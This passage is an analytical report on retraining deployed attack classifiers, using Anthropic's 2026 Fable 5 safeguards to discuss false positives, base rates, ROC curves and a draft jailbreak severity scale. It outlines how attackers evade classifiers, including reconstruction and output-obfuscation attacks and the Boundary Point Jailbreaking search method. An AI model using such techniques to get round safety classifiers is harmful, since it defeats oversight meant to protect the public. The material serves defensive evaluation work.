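# Retraining deployed attack classifiers: detection gains, false positives, release gates and disclosure

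## What a deployed attack classifier does and the two errors it makes

An attack classifier is a machine-learning model that screens the traffic of another AI system for hostile use. It looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page, email or file so that a model working for someone else will follow them. Many classifiers also look for direct requests for dangerous help. The classifier scores each request, each reply, or the two together, and if the score is high enough, the system blocks the exchange or passes it to a different model.

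Such a classifier can miss an attack or flag a harmless request, and operators expect both errors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, and that it sets them to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, as a safety margin. OpenAI said the safeguards on its Astra model may mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

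### Where the classifier sits

The simplest place for a classifier is on the input, where it scores the user's prompt before the main model answers. An output classifier scores the reply, usually while the model is still writing it, so the system can stop it partway. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one of each. The name comes from the training data, which Anthropic generated from a written "constitution" of rules on what the model may help with. Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the pair cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

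Splitting the job between two classifiers let some attacks through, because neither classifier received the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces, such as the return values of functions in a codebase, and asks the model to put them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". An output classifier that never receives the prompt is unlikely to identify the reagents.

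Their fix was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then scores the reply together with the prompt, one batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time. It needed about 50% more computing power than the older pair. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, found 2 serious holes in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 against the pair. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so this comparison rests on very few events. The exchange classifier also took longer to break. Red-teamers found one universal jailbreak (a method that worked on every target question) against it, after 100 hours, and four against the pair, after an average of 27 hours.

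To reduce computation, the same researchers added a first stage, a linear probe, which is a very small classifier that works on internal activations the main model has already computed. When the probe's score is high, a larger classifier also scores the exchange and the system combines the two results. In a month-long shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, where the classifiers scored live requests without acting on them, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. So roughly 99 in 100 of the exchanges the probe escalated would have gone through without the user noticing.

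The classifier is rarely the only defence. OpenAI also uses the main model's own refusals and offline abuse detection, so an attack the classifier misses may still fail.

### What happens when it fires

The harm a false flag does depends on what happens after the flag. The bluntest outcome is refusal. When one of Anthropic's newer models refuses a request sent through the API, the developer gets back an ordinary response with a refusal marker and, usually, the policy area that triggered it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that this can happen before the model has written anything or partway through an answer, and that developers should discard any partial text.

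A milder response is fallback, in which the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects. OpenAI's coding tool Codex may similarly reroute suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, according to the company's *Cyber Safety*.

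When a developer has enabled Anthropic's automatic fallback, a flagged request causes the interface to send later turns of the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. One false flag can therefore also downgrade a series of later requests that the classifier might have passed.

Some flags lead to delay or to action against an account. OpenAI says in its help pages that users of some models may see a message about extra safety checks that take time. It may also temporarily revoke access when suspicious cybersecurity traffic exceeds a set level. Other flags go to staff. For its own training runs and evaluations, OpenAI pages staff about the most serious alerts and gives them 30 minutes to establish that the flag is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A team can handle only a limited number of flags this way each day.

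Operators retrain classifiers after release because attackers keep finding new ways past them. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier within weeks of launch, after Amazon researchers reported a way around it. Operators also retrain to reduce false positives, which annoy users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal, and that it would keep 30 days of traffic both to defend against new attacks and to find and reduce false positives.

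### Rates, precision and the rarity of attacks

The classifier flags any input that scores at or above a threshold set by the operator. At a given threshold, the detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Together, these two rates make up the classifier's operating point.

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 200 are attacks. Its classifier detects 80% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.10%. After a new attack gets past the classifier, the operator retrains it, and the new version detects 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.25%.

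| Each day | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 160 | 190 |
| Attacks missed | 40 | 10 |
| Benign requests flagged | about 1,000 | about 2,500 |
| Precision | about 14% | about 7% |

The retrained version catches 30 more attacks a day and flags about 1,500 more benign requests, or about 50 for every extra attack caught. Precision, the share of flags that really are attacks, falls by half. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm the attacks could do and how much a false flag affects the user. Sending fifty programmers to a slightly weaker model is reasonable if it stops one serious cyberattack, but hard to justify if it only stops a mildly offensive poem.

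Precision is this low because attacks are so rare. If p is the share of requests that are attacks (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

With p at 0.0002, the benign term is much larger than the other. A classifier that caught every attack at a false-positive rate of 0.25% would have a precision of only 7.4%. For half of its flags to be right, the old version would have to keep its 80% detection rate and cut its false-positive rate to 0.016%, about a sixth of its actual rate.

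Security engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records and has two break-ins a day, with each break-in leaving traces in ten records. One record in 50,000 is therefore hostile, a tenth of the rate in the invented service. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms by then. The base-rate fallacy means judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare its target is.

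Progress in his field has been slow since then. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts the false-positive rate of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. The rate in Anthropic's shadow run was lower, at 0.05%, but screening chatbot traffic is a different task, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

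Axelsson worried that a security officer who sees too many false alarms will stop checking them. Automatic blocking doesn't depend on a person's attention, so a service can run a classifier whose precision would be too low for human review to work. The errors instead affect users, whose legitimate requests are blocked.

Two other figures are easy to misread. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a classifier gets right, is nearly useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.98% of the time and score higher than both versions in the table. In the shadow run, Cunningham and colleagues measured the share of all traffic that the system flags. This differs slightly from the false-positive rate because it includes real attacks, but the two are close when attacks are rare. The old version in the example flags 0.116% of all traffic and 0.10% of benign traffic.

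### The ROC curve and the area under it

An operator can change the threshold at any time without retraining. Lowering it makes the classifier flag more attacks and more benign requests, and raising it makes the classifier flag fewer of each. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Random scores give a straight diagonal line between these corners, while a good classifier's curve bends far towards the top left, where detection is high and false positives are few. The operating point is the point on this curve for the threshold in use.

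The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number, 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random scores. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign request, with ties counted as half. AUC can be very misleading for a deployed classifier, because nearly all of the area lies at false-positive rates that no operator would accept. A classifier that catches no attacks until its false-positive rate reaches 0.5%, and all of them after that, has an AUC of 0.995. In the invented service, it would catch nothing until the operator accepted about 5,000 false flags a day. A partial AUC, which covers only a chosen range of low false-positive rates, avoids most of this problem, and so does comparing detection rates at one acceptable false-positive rate.

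### Moving along the curve or reaching a better one

Retraining can change the operating point in two ways. It may just raise all the scores, so that the classifier flags more attacks and more benign requests at the same threshold. This moves the operating point along the same ROC curve, and the operator could have had the same result by lowering the threshold on the old version. But the new training data may also help the classifier tell attacks and benign requests apart. The curve itself then moves up, at least in the part that matters, and the operator can have fewer errors of both kinds.

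The invented numbers are consistent with either explanation. To find out which is right, the operator would lower the old version's threshold until it also flagged 0.25% of benign requests, then count the attacks it caught. If it caught 95%, retraining did not improve detection at that false positive rate. If it caught fewer, the difference is the improvement from retraining. Many retrainings probably combine both effects.

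Published before-and-after figures often mix the effect of a better classifier with the effect of a changed threshold. Anthropic reports that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, or by 87%, with its newer Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a last-generation system with thresholds that would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. That system refused 0.073% of production traffic. Measured against it, the newer system's 0.05% is a fall of about a third, so a good part of the 87% drop may come from threshold settings or from differences between the two older systems. The 0.38% is also uncertain, because Anthropic said when it introduced the first system that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

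Their comparison of systems also includes a clearer case, the change from the last-generation pair to the exchange classifier. Refusals on production traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%, and serious holes fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. Changing a threshold cannot reduce both errors at once, so this looks like a better trade-off curve, though the counts are small. The change from the two-stage system without a probe to the final system is harder to interpret. Holes fell from 0.009 to 0.005 per thousand, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, and the 0.005 figure rests on a single discovery. The result could reflect a better curve, a stricter threshold or luck.

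An operator can also change what counts as an attack. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the reason is that the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Requests that the old classifier correctly flagged became benign under the new rules, so flags on them would disappear even if the classifier were no better at telling attacks from ordinary work.

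In other cases the operator doesn't publish both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so outsiders can't place the classifier on a curve that plots one against the other. Anthropic said that its June 2026 retraining blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and flagged benign coding requests more often, but it gave no rate for the benign requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that retraining the biology classifier in August reduced fallbacks by about 85%. It gives no detection rate and says only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research.

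## The retraining of Claude Fable 5's classifiers, June to November 2026

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic changed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and its two successors at least four times. In June it made the cyber classifier stricter after outside researchers found a way to bypass it. The changes in August, September and November reduced the number of blocked requests. Anthropic published a percentage for each change, but the percentages measure different things, and it gave no detection rate with most of them.

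### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. It deliberately blocked almost everything in biology. In August, it explained that building a narrower classifier would have delayed the release for users in every other field by weeks or months. Some harmless questions triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade. By the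 time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer, so either Anthropic had already adjusted the filter or the question had scored close to the threshold.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the wide blocking by arguing that users could not have had Fable 5 with far fewer fallbacks in June. If Anthropic had held the model back, he argued, they would have had Opus for all of their requests instead of about 5% of them. This is a good argument for the typical user, but it is weaker for a biologist, who got Opus for nearly every question in the field where Fable's extra ability would have mattered most.

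Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% is an average over sessions, based on early data. Converting it to a rate per request requires knowing how long sessions are. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell at random, flagging about 0.26% of requests would affect 5% of sessions. With five requests per session, it would take about 1%. Real flags probably cluster, because someone who asks one biology question tends to ask another, and this would make the rate per request higher for the same share of sessions. The 5% also includes correct flags, and it averages over all users, from those who never mention biology or security to those who work mainly in these fields.

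Anthropic also had some evidence on detection. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner combined them with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results mostly concern known techniques and universal jailbreaks, the worst kind of failure. They did little to rule out a new technique that works on a narrow set of requests, and one appeared within days.

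### The safety margin

Anthropic uses a diagram to explain how strict it made Fable 5. Each row shows cybersecurity requests in order of risk, from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Ambiguous requests, such as a request to look for security holes in software, fall in between, and a request to build a chain of working exploits falls at the harmful end. A boundary divides each row, and the classifier allows requests on the benign side and blocks the rest.

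In the row for earlier models, Anthropic puts the boundary some way inside the benign part. The strip between the boundary and the first ambiguous request is the safety margin, where requests are probably benign but a few may not be. In the row for Fable 5, the boundary lies further towards the benign end, so the classifier blocks more harmless requests and misses fewer harmful ones.

Three more rows cover successful jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak pushes the classifier's boundary back only slightly, so the requests it gets through come from the safety margin. The attacker gains very little, because Anthropic would have been fairly happy to answer those requests anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

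The diagram simplifies by putting every request in the right place. A real classifier gives some harmful requests low scores and some harmless ones high scores. A question about protein is nowhere near the ambiguous part of biology, so a flag on it could be a mistake or the result of a margin so wide that it covers the whole subject. The user can't tell which. The operator can narrow a deliberate margin if it accepts more risk, but it has to improve the classifier to get rid of mistakes.

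When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block, in four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which they should always block;
- high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses), which they should also block until Anthropic can check who is asking;
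- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, many of which they should allow;
- benign uses, such as debugging, secure coding and installing patches, which they should leave alone.

The low-risk category overlaps heavily with the safety margin. Anthropic said it still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests so that fewer high-risk ones get through. It described any blocks on benign uses as likely false positives.

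### The Amazon report and the retraining of 30 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

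Anthropic thought the bypass was minor but trained a new cyber classifier to block it. It announced the classifier on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The announcement came 18 days after the order, and Anthropic could not offer the model to the public during that time. A company in that position has a strong reason to make sure its classifier blocks the reported technique, and less reason to spend another few weeks reducing false positives.

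According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the 99% figure to the company, so the press coverage is not a second measurement.

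Anthropic did not say how many attempts this figure is based on. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 gets through, a tester needs about 300 attempts with none getting through, and more if any do. The attempts also need to differ from one another, since 300 near-copies of one prompt would show little about how the classifier handles rewordings. Anthropic also did not give the old classifier's rate on the same attempts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

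A bigger limitation is that the 99% covers only one technique, so its effect on the overall detection rate depends on how many attackers use that technique. Suppose that 30 of the invented service's 200 daily attacks use a new technique, and that the old version misses all 30 but catches 160 of the other 170, for an overall rate of 80%. A retrained version that catches practically all of the 30 and performs the same on the rest would catch about 190 of the 200, or 95%. If only 2 of the 200 attacks used the technique, the same success against it would raise the overall rate from 80% to 81%. The operator could truthfully announce "over 99%" in both cases, even if the new version had become worse at catching older attacks.

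Anthropic did not say how many more benign coding and debugging requests the retrained classifiers flagged. The company deliberately blocks some harmless requests, but these flags are errors because coding and debugging are on its own list of activities the classifiers should allow. The likely reason is that the reported technique involved requests similar to ordinary programming work, so a classifier trained to recognise the attack also flags some of that work.

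An overall false-positive rate would have understated the effect on programmers, because the extra flags fall mainly on them. The invented service's retraining adds about 1,500 false flags a day and raises the overall rate by 0.15 percentage points. If a quarter of its benign requests are about code and all the extra flags fall on those requests, their false-positive rate rises by 0.6 points, which programmers would notice even if the overall rate looked tolerable.

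### The biology update of 7 August

Five weeks after the redeployment, Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier, based on rewritten rules about which biology questions Fable may answer. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could expect Fable to help them interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

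Anthropic used a similar diagram to show the change. At launch, the boundary was so far towards the benign end that the margin included requests that were almost certainly harmless. The update moved the boundary much closer to the dual-use requests. Anthropic said the classifier had also become better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. The 85% figure does not show how much the narrower margin and the better classifier each contributed.

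If the new classifier flags only 15 of every 100 requests that fell back under the launch classifier, it must miss some that Anthropic still wants to block, unless there were no more than 15 of those. Detection can therefore have stayed the same only if at least 85 of every 100 launch fallbacks were unnecessary. This is quite plausible for a classifier that blocked nearly all biology, since questions about symptoms are probably much more common than questions about virology. But the 85% reduction in fallbacks can't confirm it alone, and Anthropic published no detection rate with that figure.

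The figure also covers only biology, so the effect on Fable 5's total fallbacks depends on biology's share of them. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce the total by about 43% if biology accounted for half of all fallbacks, but by less than 9% if it accounted for a tenth.

### Fable 5.1 in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure is probably the August cut reported again rather than a second cut, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

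The cyber safeguards now let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries, which are programs whose source code the user often doesn't have. Anthropic regards searching binaries as a technique more commonly used by attackers. It also says that the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, its previous release.

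In the same passage, Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyber tasks. The most natural reading is that the margin is wider than Opus 5's and the false positives are fewer than Fable 5's. Otherwise the wider margin would seem to contradict the fall in false positives, because it should block more harmless requests.

Anthropic defines false positives here as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose, as part of the margin, may not count. Such requests did count in its earlier posts on cyber and biology. A company could therefore report fewer false positives by deciding that more of its blocks were intentional. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but the term may mean different things in its statements from different months.

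The Fable 5.1 release has the best published evidence on both kinds of error. For false positives, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. It then measured how many of these sessions each model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This measure is much closer to a false-positive rate than a count of interventions is, because every model is tested on the same supposedly benign sessions. However, it depends on the language model having labelled the sessions correctly, and it covers only cyber-related work, so it can't be compared with rates for all traffic.

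On detection, Anthropic measured recall, which is another name for the detection rate, on a set of harmful cyber requests. It says Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning that they flag all or very nearly all of the examples. That is reassuring about requests of the kind in the test. But a saturated test is a poor instrument for comparing a new classifier with an old one, since a version that had become slightly worse on harder requests could still get full marks. Disguised attacks are harder to detect than open requests, and Anthropic tested them separately:

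- In its own test, an automated attacker had 400 calls to the model, learned each time whether the system had blocked it, and could go back and try again. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 came out comparably robust to Fable 5.
- Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone or finding a universal jailbreak.
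- 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

Together, these results make it unlikely that the fall in interventions came with a large loss of detection, but they can't exclude a small one. The contractors' results concern Fable 5.1, so they alone don't show a change from Fable 5. The comparison between the two models is based on eight runs of each.

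### Fable 5.2 in November

The next version, Fable 5.2, again blocked fewer requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that, by Anthropic's count, blocked requests fell from the previous version by about 55% overall, about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. The numbers come from early testing on three of Anthropic's own products, claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, so they may not hold for developers who use the model through the API.

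If cyber and biology were the only two kinds of block, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cyber, because only that mix turns a 60% fall in cyber blocks and a 40% fall in biology blocks into an overall fall of 55%. All three percentages are rounded, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. A service with more biologists among its users would see a smaller overall drop from the same classifiers.

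Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but Pogorelec reports the fall in blocks without a detection rate. That rate matters because a classifier can block less by missing more attacks. The retrained classifier in the invented service flags 190 attacks and about 2,500 benign requests a day, about 2,690 in all. A new version with 55% fewer flags would make about 1,210. It might still catch all 190 attacks and wrongly flag only 1,020 benign requests. Or it might make 55% fewer flags of each kind, catching about 86 attacks and wrongly flagging 1,125 benign requests, which would lower its detection rate from 95% to 43%. The two versions differ by only about 105 false flags a day, so users would hardly notice the difference.

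The newsletter writer thezvi describes the cyber safeguards of Fable 5.2 as similar to those of Opus 5.5 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If so, part of the fall in blocks may come from a decision to bring Fable's rules closer to those of the Opus models, which had blocked less in September. Anthropic may also have a better classifier, but a count of blocks can't be used to tell how much each change contributed.

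### Why the percentages do not multiply

The table shows why these figures can't be combined into a single measure of progress. For example, the 60% cuts in cyber blocks in September and November can't be compounded into an 84% fall.

| Update | Published figure | What it counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 9 June | Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback, all subjects | None |
| Cyber classifier, 30 June | Over 99% | Blocks on one reported technique | No rate given for the old classifier |
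| Biology classifier, 7 August | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests | The classifier before the update |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Roughly 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per session, for some users | Not stated by Axios |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer (cyber 60%, biology 40%) | Blocks in early tests on three products | Fable 5.1 |

The September cut might be measured from the launch classifier or from the stricter one of 30 June, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the two differed. Suppose the launch classifier made 100 cyber interventions in a given amount of traffic and the June retraining raised this to 150. A 60% cut from the June level leaves 60, which is only 40% below the launch level. Every later comparison with the launch therefore depends on the missing June figure, and multiplying only the reported reductions leaves out the one update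 that increased interventions.

Biology has the most nearly continuous record, because Fable 5.1 apparently kept the August safeguards. Combining the 85% and 40% reductions would leave 9% of the launch fallbacks, but even this is a rough guess, since the August and November tests used different traffic. People also change what they ask once they learn what the model will answer. For example, a biologist who gave up on Fable in June would have generated no biology fallbacks in July, but may have generated quite a few after returning with harder questions following the August update.

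## Deciding how to respond to a newly found attack

An operator that learns of a way past its classifier has six main options. It can do nothing, lower the threshold, add a narrow rule against that technique, retrain the classifier, restrict the model to verified users, or withdraw the model. The options differ in how quickly they take effect, how many variants of the attack they stop and how many harmless requests they block. The times in the table are rough estimates.

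| Response | Speed | Reach over variants | Usual cost in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Immediate | None | None |
| Lower the threshold | Minutes to hours | Only variants that score just below the old threshold | Moderate to high, across all subjects |
| Narrow rule | Hours to days | Poor | Low, unless the attack looks like ordinary work |
| Retrain | Days to weeks | Fair to good, depending on the training data | Varies, and falls mostly on requests that resemble the attack |
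| Verified users only | Hours if a checking system exists, otherwise weeks | Good, except against verified users | Everyone who can't get verified loses access |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Complete, for that model | Every harmless request |

An operator that takes no immediate action can still save examples of the technique for its next scheduled retraining. Waiting is reasonable when the attacker gains nothing of value.

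Lowering the threshold helps only if the attack scored just below it. An attack that looks like ordinary programming may get a similar score, in which case a threshold low enough to catch it would also block a lot of legitimate work.

A narrow rule, such as a text pattern or a small classifier for one technique, works well against an attack with an odd feature like unusual Unicode characters, but attackers can reword their prompts to evade it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. That limit also applies to retrained classifiers, so the proof is no reason to prefer retraining. In practice, the two options differ in how much an attacker has to reword a prompt to get past them.

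Attackers can also automate the rewording. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the UK's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the system always refuses and adds random distortion until some get through. The share that gets through serves as a score. The attacker then reduces the distortion step by step, adjusting the attack text to keep the score high, until the prompts read normally and still work. The method requires only the system's responses, so a rule that matches one wording probably won't last long against someone who can make many attempts.

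Restricting access works only if the operator can already check who its users are. In June, Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. Checks also exclude legitimate users. Mythos 5 is open only to approved organisations, and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, argues in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for access.

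Withdrawing a model can take only hours. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the White House sent its letter at about 5:30 p.m. on 12 June, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. But attackers can switch to another model. The research group FAR.AI tested four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Withdrawing a model therefore helps mainly when that model can do something dangerous that the more easily broken ones can't.

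An operator can also combine these measures, for example by lowering the threshold for a week while it trains a new version.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Choosing between these options requires some estimate of how bad the attack is. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

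- Capability gain is how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if only some of the outputs work and an expert has to pick them out.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
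- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Anthropic adds the scores and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4. Its example of CJS-0 is a tutorial demonstration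 of SQL injection, a common attack on databases.

Anthropic can raise the computed level at its discretion but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), a jailbreak that would take a long time to patch, and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings.

The floor protects against underrating a jailbreak, but adding the scores can overrate one. Suppose all four axes ran from 0 to 4. A public, easy trick that worked on everything but gave attackers very little help would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret, difficult technique that produced an expert-level attack on one target would score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. Anthropic could raise the secret technique's level, but the floor rule would prevent it from lowering the trick's level.

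Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak is then rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

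A jailbreak's rating can go out of date because, as other companies release stronger models, the same jailbreak gives attackers less that they couldn't get elsewhere. An operator that retrained against a technique in June might still be blocking harmless requests a few months later for very little benefit, so it makes sense to rescore old jailbreaks as well as score new ones.

### Using severity to choose a response

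Anthropic says it will match its response to the severity of the attack. Its redeployment announcement describes the response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. For these attacks, Anthropic will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. CNAS proposes similarly escalating responses for the US government, starting with patching the jailbreak, then correcting the safeguards more widely, restricting access to users with verified identities, and finally cutting off public access.

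The level is a reasonable guide to urgency, but the separate scores are more useful for choosing the response. If a technique is broad, a narrow rule will miss most of its uses, so the operator should retrain. If it is already public, the operator may need a temporary measure within hours, even a crude one. If a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, the operator usually has time to retrain carefully and test the result. Restricting access or withdrawing the model makes sense when the capability gain is very high and no faster fix works.

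The scale doesn't account for how much a fix would disrupt legitimate users. Two jailbreaks can have the same level even if one depends on strange characters that almost no legitimate user types and the other on a phrase that programmers use every day. An operator should be much more reluctant to block the phrase than the characters, and at CJS-0 or CJS-1 it will often be better not to block the phrase.

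Outside comment on the draft has focused on other gaps. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used CVSS scores alone to decide what to fix first, even though they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected system is. The newsletter expects the same problem with jailbreaks, because a jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with access to production systems. It also objects to AI companies owning the scale used to rate their own products.

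CNAS proposes that government agencies assess severity. Its four axes include one missing from Anthropic's draft: whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended autonomous task. The distinction matters for cyberattacks because they often take many steps.

An older score, from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, treats other models in almost the opposite way. It gives up to 4 of its 10 points for the share of vendors and models that a jailbreak affects, whereas on Anthropic's scale a jailbreak scores lower if the attacker could get the same help from other models. 0DIN's score is useful for finding weaknesses that the whole industry shares, while Anthropic's is better for deciding whether one company's fix would deprive attackers of anything.

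Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of its own framework in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that also grades scope and ease of deployment. A shared framework would reduce the risk of every company using a different scale, but it doesn't resolve the objection about ownership.

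### Whether the June bypass warranted retraining

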